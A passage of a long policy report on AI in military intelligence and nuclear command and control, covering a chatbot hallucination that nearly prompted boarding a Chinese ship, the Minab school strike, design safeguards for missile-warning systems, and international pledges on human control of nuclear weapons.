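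Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN, so their reports do not confirm it. CNN's four sources may have learned some of the details from the same internal account, and they may have had motives such as slowing the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. Still, CNN separated what each source could confirm, and nobody in the government seems to have denied the story.

Nobody seems to have officially confirmed it either. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese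 experts but no government official.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened. Their letter cited press reports and called the cause only a "potential" AI hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened an investigation.

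### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, what the ship was actually carrying, or where it was going. Other details that would help explain the error are also missing.

| Unknown | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot the analyst used | If it was an outdated model, a newer one might have avoided the error |
| What the analyst typed | A leading question, such as which weapons parts were on board, could have invited a false answer |
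| The real cargo | Mistaking an industrial part for a similar nuclear one is a smaller error than inventing a part |
| What checks came before release | If a supervisor had already approved the intelligence report, adding another supervisor might not help |
| Who found the error, and why they looked | A routine review would have a good chance of catching the next error, but a lucky question might not |

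How dangerous the episode was depends mostly on why officials re-examined the intelligence. If officers always do this before boarding a foreign ship, the military had a working safeguard, and a high-reliability theorist could count the case as a success. But if the check happened only because one official was suspicious, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said only that officials had looked more closely at the intelligence before the planned operation.

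They also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without knowing how many errors there were, or how many AI-assisted reports were correct, nobody outside the government can estimate an error rate.

### How a guess became an intelligence report

Several people passed on the chatbot's conclusion before armed personnel prepared to act on it, and each of them could have left out some of its uncertainty.

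The original evidence was probably incomplete. A manifest records what a shipper declared, which may be vague or untrue, and the analyst seems to have had intelligence about the manifest rather than a confirmed list of the cargo. The chatbot had to fill in the rest. Language models often write just as fluently when their evidence is weak, so if the answer did not separate the intercepted facts from the chatbot's inferences, the analyst had no easy way to tell them apart.

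The analyst then accepted the answer, possibly because of automation bias, but possibly because of haste or a lack of other evidence to compare it with. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence. An analyst who already suspected the ship would have been especially vulnerable to this false confidence, but nobody has reported what the analyst believed beforehand.

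The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Readers normally assume that a trained person has weighed the evidence in such a document. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts at American intelligence agencies are supposed to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. It isn't publicly known whether this document did either or mentioned the chatbot. Officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated, which suggests that the document did not make it obvious.

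Distance probably made the problem worse. According to the senators' letter, Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the intelligence. The ship was in the Middle East, in another command's area. Commanders there may not have known the analyst or had an easy way to ask how the conclusion was reached. The Maritime Executive writes that they treated the report as accurate and began to prepare.

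An order to a boarding team has to be definite, even when there is a 40% chance that the cargo is dangerous, because the team either boards the ship or doesn't. Whoever gives the order has to weigh the uncertainty first, which is possible only if it is still visible.

The KGB's required format had hidden its London officers' doubts in much the same way. Those officers knew they did not believe what they were sending, but the American analyst may have had no doubts to report.

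### What a standard format can do to the odds

Invented numbers can show how much the format might matter. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspected ships carries nuclear components. A chatbot recognises 90% of those cargoes but also mistakes 2% of harmless cargoes for nuclear components. A careful analyst working from separate evidence would catch 95% of these mistakes and never reject a correct answer.

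Among a million such ships, the chatbot would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 19,980, so its warnings would be right only about 4% of the time. A careful check would cut the false warnings to 999, and a warning that passed the check would be right about 47% of the time.

| What a commander believes about the warning | Chance that the cargo is nuclear |
|---|---|
| A chatbot produced it and nobody checked | 4% |
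| An analyst checked it against separate evidence | 47% |
| Two analysts with separate chatbots and evidence reached the same conclusion | 99.9% |

A 4% chance would be a good reason to look for more evidence rather than send armed personnel. A commander who wrongly assumed that the usual checks had taken place would think that chance was more than ten times as high.

The danger in the last row exists whenever intelligence circulates widely. If two headquarters repeat the same claim and a reader takes them for separate sources, a weak guess can look almost certain. CNN's sources did not say that this happened with the Chinese ship. Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that analysts should keep the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This practice helps only if the sources are independent.

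Labelling AI-assisted passages would be an easy partial remedy, since it would show commanders which row of the table they were in. But if analysts used AI for nearly everything, including correcting spelling, nearly every document would carry a label and readers would stop noticing it. A useful label would have to show which conclusions came from the AI and whether anyone had checked them. According to Schuler, American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

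### Would people have made the same mistake without AI?

American intelligence was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo in 1993, long before chatbots. US officials accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The Chinese government was furious, and the US government refused to apologise.

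The *Yinhe* case suggests that an error like the one in 2026 could happen without AI. A tired analyst could have misread a manifest and written a confident report. To show that the chatbot made things worse, an inquiry would need to compare error rates in similar reports written with and without AI. It should also count the dangerous cargoes missed in each group, because an AI tool that raised some false alarms might still find real shipments that people overlooked.

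AI does seem to have changed the episode in one way, by making it easier to miss that the evidence was thin. Writing an official-looking document used to take some effort and knowledge of the subject, which gave the writer a chance to notice such problems. If a chatbot supplies both the conclusion and the finished text, an analyst can skip that work. This is a reasonable guess about what happened here, but CNN's sources did not say how much of the document the analyst wrote or how long the analyst spent on it.

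The Maritime Executive notes that newer models are less likely to invent facts than older ones. Switching to a better chatbot, which a defender of the component view could recommend, might not reduce the number of false reports if analysts trusted it more and checked it less, as the officer did with the improved machine in the earlier calculation.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The US military had made a much deadlier error a few weeks or months earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. American records still listed the school as a naval facility.

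Published death counts differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, puts the total at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. These figures may be compatible, because the lowest counts only children and the others seem to include adults.

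A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised by The Decoder, traced the error to 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Officials later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. According to *The New York Times*, the imagery they used was seven years old.

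The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target list. GAO warned in 2020 of long-standing problems with the system.

Commanders could have requested target vetting, an optional, separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but nobody has established whether they did so for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he had struggled to find enough people for it as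 early as 2017.

### What Maven did, and what it may not have done

Project Maven began as an effort to use AI on military imagery. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data and helps officers choose targets. During the war it included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times reports that the software produced hundreds of coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Unlike the first account, which credits the AI with choosing targets, this could mean that the AI mostly located or organised targets that people had chosen.

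None of these accounts establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it, or only displayed an old database entry. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it used Claude. According to Particle.news, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans had approved the strike.

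Human approval of the strike does not show how carefully anyone checked the target. When Air Force Times covered the inquiries, officials had still not explained whether a human had verified the target's accuracy.

### Why better AI might not have saved the school

The best argument for blaming data and organisation is that the error existed before the AI was involved. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officers using paper maps and the same database entry would still have believed that the building was a naval facility, and a program that read the intelligence without error would also have identified the wrong target. Former military officials and other people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, not AI.

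AI might have prevented the strike if the military had used it differently. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could have worked in Minab, if the public maps showed the school. It would also raise false alarms, for example when a map is out of date or an enemy deliberately mislabels a base, so people would still have to investigate each mismatch.

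On the other side of the argument, Maven's speed made old data more dangerous, without introducing any error of its own, if it let commanders attack more targets than their staff could check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each one for just twenty minutes would take about 42 people, each working an eight-hour shift. That is a small number for the US military, but Shanahan's complaint suggests that trained people were scarce, and The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* warning that human oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded.

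Lack of time on the day does not fully explain the failure, however. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began, and the note about the school had been in a government computer for seven years. On the public evidence, the failure seems to have come mainly from problems with data and organisation, and AI may have made it worse by increasing the pace. Logs showing who or what put the school on the strike list, and how long anyone spent checking it, could overturn that judgement.

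The two cases therefore need different remedies. The ship's cargo was reported as a nuclear threat because a chatbot supplied a false claim and people passed it on without saying it was uncertain. Better checks on chatbots would address that problem, but they would not have helped the school in Minab. There, an analyst had recorded accurate information that should have raised doubt, but that doubt never reached the people choosing targets. Connecting the target databases would address that failure, though not the false report about the ship. In both cases, it would help if commanders could see where a claim came from, how old it was and who had last checked it.

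### A false belief about a nuclear power

Neither the planned boarding nor the Minab strike involved nuclear command, and neither shows that AI has corrupted missile warning. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China has them, so a false belief about a Chinese ship could affect how two nuclear-armed governments judge each other.

If American leaders had believed the report, they might have concluded that China was secretly spreading nuclear weapons technology during a war. That would have changed how they perceived the threat and how they reacted to any later alarm. The two-sensor rule covers only missiles, so it would not protect them from a false report about Chinese intentions. Erskine and Miller had predicted this kind of indirect influence on decisions about war.

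If Chinese officials knew the cargo was harmless, they might have seen the American explanation as a pretext and sent warships to protect other vessels. American analysts could then have read the warships as evidence that China had something to hide. Each government would have been reacting to the other's real actions, even though the original claim was false.

The claim that the report "almost started a war", however, is one anonymous source's opinion. A serious diplomatic crisis was more likely than war, as The Maritime Executive suggests, although the war with Iran would have made such a crisis harder to contain. The *Yinhe* dispute ended without fighting, and a boarding in 2026 would have had to go badly wrong, or lead to several more bad decisions, before the use of nuclear weapons became a possibility.

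The officials who stopped the boarding could also postpone the operation while they checked the intelligence, because a ship takes days or weeks to cross an ocean. A president deciding whether to launch under attack would have no time to trace a claim back to the analyst who wrote it, so any false beliefs about the adversary would have to be corrected before the alarm.

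## Designing AI for US nuclear warning and decision support

American officials want more AI in NC3 but have said little about which tools they have in mind. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) takes this testimony as a sign of growing momentum. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) contrast it with the 2018 review of nuclear policy, in which the government promised better data analysis for the president but did not mention AI.

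Cotton also set a limit, saying a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress has adopted a policy statement with a similar aim. The meaning of "executing" is fairly clear, but "informing" could cover almost everything on a warning screen, including the first alert, which software already raises without human action. Cotton probably meant something narrower.

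### Tools in use, plans and guesses

Accounts differ on how far the integration of AI into NC3 has gone. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Six months earlier, however, Cotton had told the Senate about opportunities to adopt AI in "the nuclear systems architecture", which sounds like such an intention. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, said at a 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also describes the integration as already under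 way.

Saltini and colleagues also think it highly likely that work on advanced AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have let researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories test their models. This is weak evidence about command systems, because the companies described scientific research and risk assessment, not tools for nuclear warning crews.

The table separates what is in use from what is planned or guessed. It draws on Mishra and Reiner, Saltini and colleagues, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* (2026) and Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

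| Status | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In use for missile warning | Rule-based software | Identifies launches and their paths for crews to check |
| In use at NORAD | Pathfinder | Combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors |
| In use in conventional forces | NATO's Maven Smart System | Helps headquarters staff follow events and make decisions |
| In development in 2024 | Northrop Grumman software for the US Space Force | Uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks |
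| Planned in 2026 | A Defense Innovation Unit project | Finds connections between satellite, radar and other intelligence data |
| Planned in 2026 | An Air Force interface for Minuteman III | Brings together maintenance data from 60 separate systems |
| Inferred by outsiders | Tools that suggest responses and re-rank targets | Speed up decisions and planning in a crisis |

None of these accounts identifies a machine-learning tool that helps officers decide whether to call the president, but secrecy makes it hard to know whether one exists. Budgets provide little further evidence. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites an estimate of $946 billion over ten years for operating and modernising US nuclear forces, but that total does not show how much would go to AI.

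### What a commander would see, ask and fear

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one picture. The warning system already does this by matching satellite detections with radar tracks. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that look faulty. Correll favours adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning network. In written answers published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), he said that a wider range of sources would make warnings more accurate.

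If software fuses more of the sensor data, a commander might see one assessed track instead of several separate reports. In June 1980, officers doubted a false attack warning partly because different command posts were seeing different numbers, and a fused display could remove that kind of clue. The commander might also ask how confident the software is instead of whether the satellites and radars agree. The people who could answer may work in another command, because US Space Command runs the sensors and the system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system.

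If software removes most false tracks, any track that remains is more likely to be real and should cause more fear. In the example from the Petrov case, an alarm meant a 0.1% chance of attack for a calm government and 50% for a frightened one. Cutting false alarms to a tenth, while still detecting 99% of attacks, would raise those figures to about 1% and 91%. The extra fear would be reasonable if the improvement were real. But if the software did well in tests and no better than the old system in a war, the frightened government would put the chance of attack at 91% when it was still 50%.

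Option-generating tools would affect a later stage, the briefing. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments, not just list options, but they infer this from official priorities and do not describe an actual program. A president would probably hear the results from the STRATCOM commander.

A ready-made list encourages people to choose from it. If every item is a strike, the commander may compare strikes without considering what the country would lose by waiting for the radar data. The tool may also base all its options on one interpretation of the adversary's actions, such as that a few missiles are the start of a much larger attack. Detailed responses to that larger attack could make it seem more likely, just as added detail made scenarios seem more likely to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

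Biased training data could have a similar effect. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation reported that speakers at a deterrence symposium feared poor data would lead to escalatory decisions. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the newer ones Jensen and colleagues tested were still often inconsistent.

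Adaptive targeting means revising targets and strike plans as new information arrives. The 2022 review of nuclear policy listed "adaptive nuclear planning" among the essential functions of NC3. Planners used to build strike options from fixed flight profiles and prearranged logistics. Saltini and colleagues describe a possible replacement for this method that would keep generating and re-ranking options during a crisis.

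A commander would then see a current target list, which helps if an enemy launcher has moved. But the list could change between the briefing and the president's answer, so the commander would need to ask what had changed and on what evidence. The school in Minab was on a target list because of an old database entry, and faster re-ranking would not have corrected that entry.

Adaptive targeting could also make both sides more afraid, even if the software worked perfectly. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find mobile launchers and submarines, a country that depended on them would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike early. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an adversary might see a search for conventional targets and wrongly conclude that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. An American commander who understood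 this might expect the adversary to fire early.

### The case for adoption

Supporters of adopting AI first cite the amount of data. Agahi writes that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite, radar and other intelligence quickly enough in a crisis. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD's data stayed in separate systems before Pathfinder, so nobody could see all of it together. More staff would not fully solve this problem, because they would still have to combine their findings within a few minutes.

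Many NC3 components also use old analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing with digital systems. Engineers have to write new software with or without AI, so the alternative to AI is new software with its own faults rather than a familiar system whose faults are well understood.

AI might also detect preparations hours before a launch, giving leaders time to telephone the adversary or move bombers to safer bases. The KGB's RYaN programme is a reason for caution, since its officers also looked for early signs of an attack and found many that had innocent explanations. An early warning is much more useful if it leads to a telephone call than to an alert that the other side can see.

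AI's clearest benefit would be fewer false alarms, but past cases suggest that it would not have prevented all of them. In 1980, NORAD's engineers could deal with corrupted messages by adding ordinary error-checking codes. A program trained on years of autumn sunlight might have rejected the false launches that Petrov saw in 1983, but the Soviet system had been in service only since 1982 and could not have supplied that much data. In 1995, the Russian radar crew needed Norway's notice of the launch, which better software could not have provided.

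Some uses of AI carry little risk. If AI wrongly predicts that a Minuteman part will fail, a technician has time to inspect it. Shanahan, who is wary of AI elsewhere in NC3, expects it to be highly valuable in warhead design and weapon safety.

### The case for caution

Warning satellites detect missile launches every day, so developers have plenty of examples for training software to tell a rocket from sunlight, but they have none of a nuclear missile attack. They can simulate attacks, but the simulations depend on their assumptions about how an enemy would begin. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would have to run about 300 different simulations without a single miss, and the result would apply only to attacks resembling the simulated ones.

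Newer kinds of AI are also harder to understand. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify. An engineer can trace a rule-based program's alert back to the rule that caused it, but usually can't do the same with a neural network that has millions of learned values. Having the software generate explanations is not a reliable solution, because Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

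Crews could also lose skills. NORAD's officers held several routine conferences a day in 1979, and each gave them practice in judging an unclear signal. Software that settled nearly all such cases would leave them with only the strangest ones, as Bainbridge's paper on automation would predict. Rare signals are easier to miss. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

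Errors can also spread between connected systems. Shanahan worries that a small mistake in one model could grow as other models use its output, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were reading. Hays adds that digital equipment creates new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Correll seems to share part of this concern. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports Correll's view that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

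On this evidence, AI is easiest to justify for maintenance, finding faulty sensors and filtering false tracks, because engineers have real data for these tasks and can check the results. It is hardest to justify for recommending responses within a few minutes of a warning, because nobody has real data for that task and the commander would have almost no time to question the advice.

### Showing uncertainty and sources

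If officials adopt these tools, the sociotechnical view suggests designing the crew's work together with the software, including by showing people how uncertain a warning is. Petrov's computer rated its false warning as highly reliable, which could have misled an officer who knew less about the system. A confidence figure is useful if warnings rated 90% are correct about 90% of the time. Engineers can check this for detecting launches, but not for recognising attacks.

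For attacks, showing the evidence would be more honest. A display could list which kinds of sensor had detected the missiles, which had not yet had a chance to, how old the intelligence was, and which conclusions came from AI. Operators would judge a lack of radar detections very differently if they knew the missiles were not yet in radar range. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule might have exposed the false report on the Chinese ship sooner.

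Details about uncertainty take time to read, and warning crews have only about three minutes. A president on a telephone call may not see the display at all, so someone would have to state the main uncertainty in a sentence. A display full of caveats could also lead a crew to hesitate over a real attack.

### Keeping independent checks independent

The two-sensor rule is effective because satellites and radars rarely fail for the same reason at the same time. If one AI program processed the data from both, a flaw in the program could produce two false detections that seemed to confirm each other. The same could happen if two programs were trained on the same faulty data, or if a satellite alert made the radar software more likely to report a missile.

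Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this. If each channel has a chance *f* of a false alarm on a given night, and a share *s* of those false alarms comes from causes that affect both channels, the chance that both give a false alarm is

*s* × *f* + [(1 − *s*) × *f*]².

The table uses an invented false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 nights for each channel.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause (*s*) | Both channels give a false alarm about once in |
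|---|---|
| 0% | 2,700 years |
| 1% | 250 years |
| 5% | 54 years |
| 20% | 14 years |

Even a small overlap removes most of the protection. A fused system could reduce each channel's false alarms and still make double false alarms more common. If *f* fell by half but *s* rose from 1% to 20%, a double false alarm would occur about once every 27 years instead of once every 250.

Having separate teams write versions of the same program only partly prevents the versions from failing together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, apparently because people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

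Real independence between the warning channels would therefore require different sensors, separate training data and separate software, which costs more and gives up some of the advantages of fusion. The channels would also disagree more often, and crews would have to resolve each disagreement. One compromise would give crews a fused display for understanding events but require the two original channels to confirm an attack without using that display.

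### Recording a human judgement first

An officer could look at the sensor data and record a judgement before seeing the software's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking them to decide first. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so warning crews might try to bypass them. The task was also very different from missile warning.

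Engineers could also compare officers' recorded first and final answers to measure how often crews deferred to the software. That rate is the figure missing from the earlier calculation of how many false alarms get past both the software and the crew. Engineers could also see whether the rate rose after a software update or a long quiet period.

This measure has drawbacks. Officers who have committed to an answer may defend it against better advice, as groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop seemed to do. It also takes perhaps half a minute of the three available. It is possible only where people can make sense of the data unaided. With infrared readings from the whole planet, for example, the software would still have to choose what the officer looked at.

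### Testing crews with their tools

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

The reviewed studies used older AI and mostly civilian tasks, but they suggest that adding a person does not always make a system safer. As detection software improves, an officer who overrules it may more often be wrong, so a crew needs to know when overruling it is likely to help. This does not justify removing the officer, because nobody can measure whether the officer or the software would be better at recognising a real attack.

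Testers could run the same set of simulated attacks and false alarms three ways, with the crew alone, the software alone and both together. Exercises should include cases where the software is wrong and the crew has evidence against it, as well as cases where the crew's first impression is wrong. If only the software were ever wrong, officers might learn to distrust it. Frequent exercises could also show crews simulated attacks more often, which might reduce the kind of misses that Wolfe and colleagues found with rare targets. Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that exercises should depart from the script, because crews still made their old errors when that happened.

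The November 1979 alarm is a reason to keep simulated data away from live screens. A separate test centre does this, but it costs money and takes crews off watch while they train. Every significant software update would need new tests, so a model that developers updated monthly would be a poor fit. Shanahan also cautions that no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis.

Someone would also have to be in charge of the tests, and Hays complains that too many organisations share responsibility for modernising NC3. Correll promised senators "comprehensive end-to-end testing" of the warning system. Extending those tests to include crews and their AI tools would be sensible.

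### Deciding under attack without launching under attack

Most of these measures take time, and AI can save only a little. On Blair's timeline, software that cut the crews' assessment from three minutes to one would save two minutes. Commanders might expect a decision sooner instead of using those minutes for checking, unless a rule reserved them for the crew or the president.

Under a proposed policy called decide under attack, the president could still choose a response while enemy missiles were in flight, but American forces would not launch until nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. The United States already has sensors that detect such explosions. The order would lapse if the warning was false and no explosions followed. In a real attack, the order would already exist even if the president had been killed or cut off.

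A launch under attack requires a decision by about minute seventeen. With a delayed launch, the Pentagon only has to send the order before the warheads arrive around minute twenty-seven. Checking the president's code and sending the order takes about three minutes, so the president could decide as late as minute twenty-four. That would leave fourteen minutes for the decision instead of seven, and data from the ground radars would normally be available by then. The president would gain much less time if the missiles were fired from submarines near the coast.

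The main objection is that an adversary could be more confident of destroying the missiles in their silos, which would weaken deterrence. Chambers and colleagues raised the same objection to giving up prompt launch. Correll told senators that land-based missiles are the most responsive part of the nuclear force, and opposed lowering their alert level because they deter anything less than a full-scale attack on them.

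Part of Correll's argument would still hold after the change, because an attacker would need to hit hundreds of silos spread over several states, and a small strike would achieve little. The United States would, however, lose the chance to use those missiles before they were destroyed. How much that matters depends on whether submarines and surviving bombers are enough to deter an attack by themselves. Supporters of the proposal think they are. If AI made submarines easier to find, as Shanahan fears, the objection to the proposal would become much stronger.

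The proposal also has practical drawbacks. The order would have to reach submarines and bombers after an attack had begun to destroy command posts, so communications would need to be more resilient than if the order were sent beforehand. People would need to check that the explosions matched the attack reported to the president, in case a single accident or terrorist bomb coincided with a false alarm. If software made this check alone, the arrangement would be uncomfortably similar to the Soviet Perimeter system.

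An adversary might doubt that the United States would hold its missiles back, and so might not relax its own forces. Even so, holding them back would protect against an American launch on a false warning.

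## Rules that require human control of nuclear weapons

Each government decides for itself how to design its warning software and how quickly its missiles can launch. Several governments have publicly promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different steps. The narrowest covers only the decision to use the weapons, while broader ones also cover the information behind that decision.

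### From a three-country pledge to a UN resolution

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments promised to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. This covers what leaders hear before they decide, as well as sending and carrying out the order. They also said they would give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information, but did not say how long that was.

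The US Department of Defense made almost the same promise that October in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which sets out the administration's nuclear policy. The department said a human would stay in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Neither promise is legally binding, and a later president can replace a posture review. But General Cotton repeated the wording to the Senate in 2025, after that administration had left office.

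President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a narrower statement when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first statement of this kind that China had made jointly with the United States. It did not mention warning, intelligence or targeting, and it included no way to verify compliance.

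A month later Biden signed the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress made human control part of official policy. Under section 1638, AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. A "positive" action is one that a person has to take, so a machine that launched unless somebody stopped it would not meet this requirement. The section also protects the functioning of the weapons and the validation of orders, but it does not mention the information a president receives.

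Congress wrote the section as a statement of policy, with no penalty and no ban on spending. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

The broadest wording comes from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the demand is not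 legally binding.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons, and three of those six had made the broad promise of 2022.

It is not clear why those three voted against a rule so close to their own. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an explanation from the American delegation, but it concerns a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the Americans said might lead to a "global governance regime" for AI. France and Britain did not vote against that resolution, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear text itself. They may have disliked its call to publish their policies,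 or the way it linked human control to nuclear disarmament.

Diplomats had another chance to agree on a rule at the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The treaty's 191 parties need a consensus to adopt a final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Negotiators had removed those words by the fourth revision, which mentioned only discussions about the risks and benefits of new technologies.

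The conference then failed to adopt even the weaker text, but AI was not the main reason. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. The next review conference is in 2031.

The table compares the promises.

| Text | Who made it | Legal force | Steps covered |
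|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Political promise | Information for leaders, decision, carrying out the order |
| Posture review of 2022 | United States | Policy of one administration | The same |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | Political promise | Decision only |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | US Congress | Statement of policy in law | Carrying out the president's decision, validation of orders, functioning of weapons |
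| UN resolution, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Recommendation to governments | The whole NC3 system |
| NPT conference, 2026 | Nobody | No agreed document | None |

In early December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). None of the nuclear powers attended their conference.

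### What China and Russia have accepted

China has accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but has not endorsed the broader wording of the UN resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not one of the nine opponents, so it must have abstained. Its abstention does not show whether it objects to human control of warning systems or to another part of the text.

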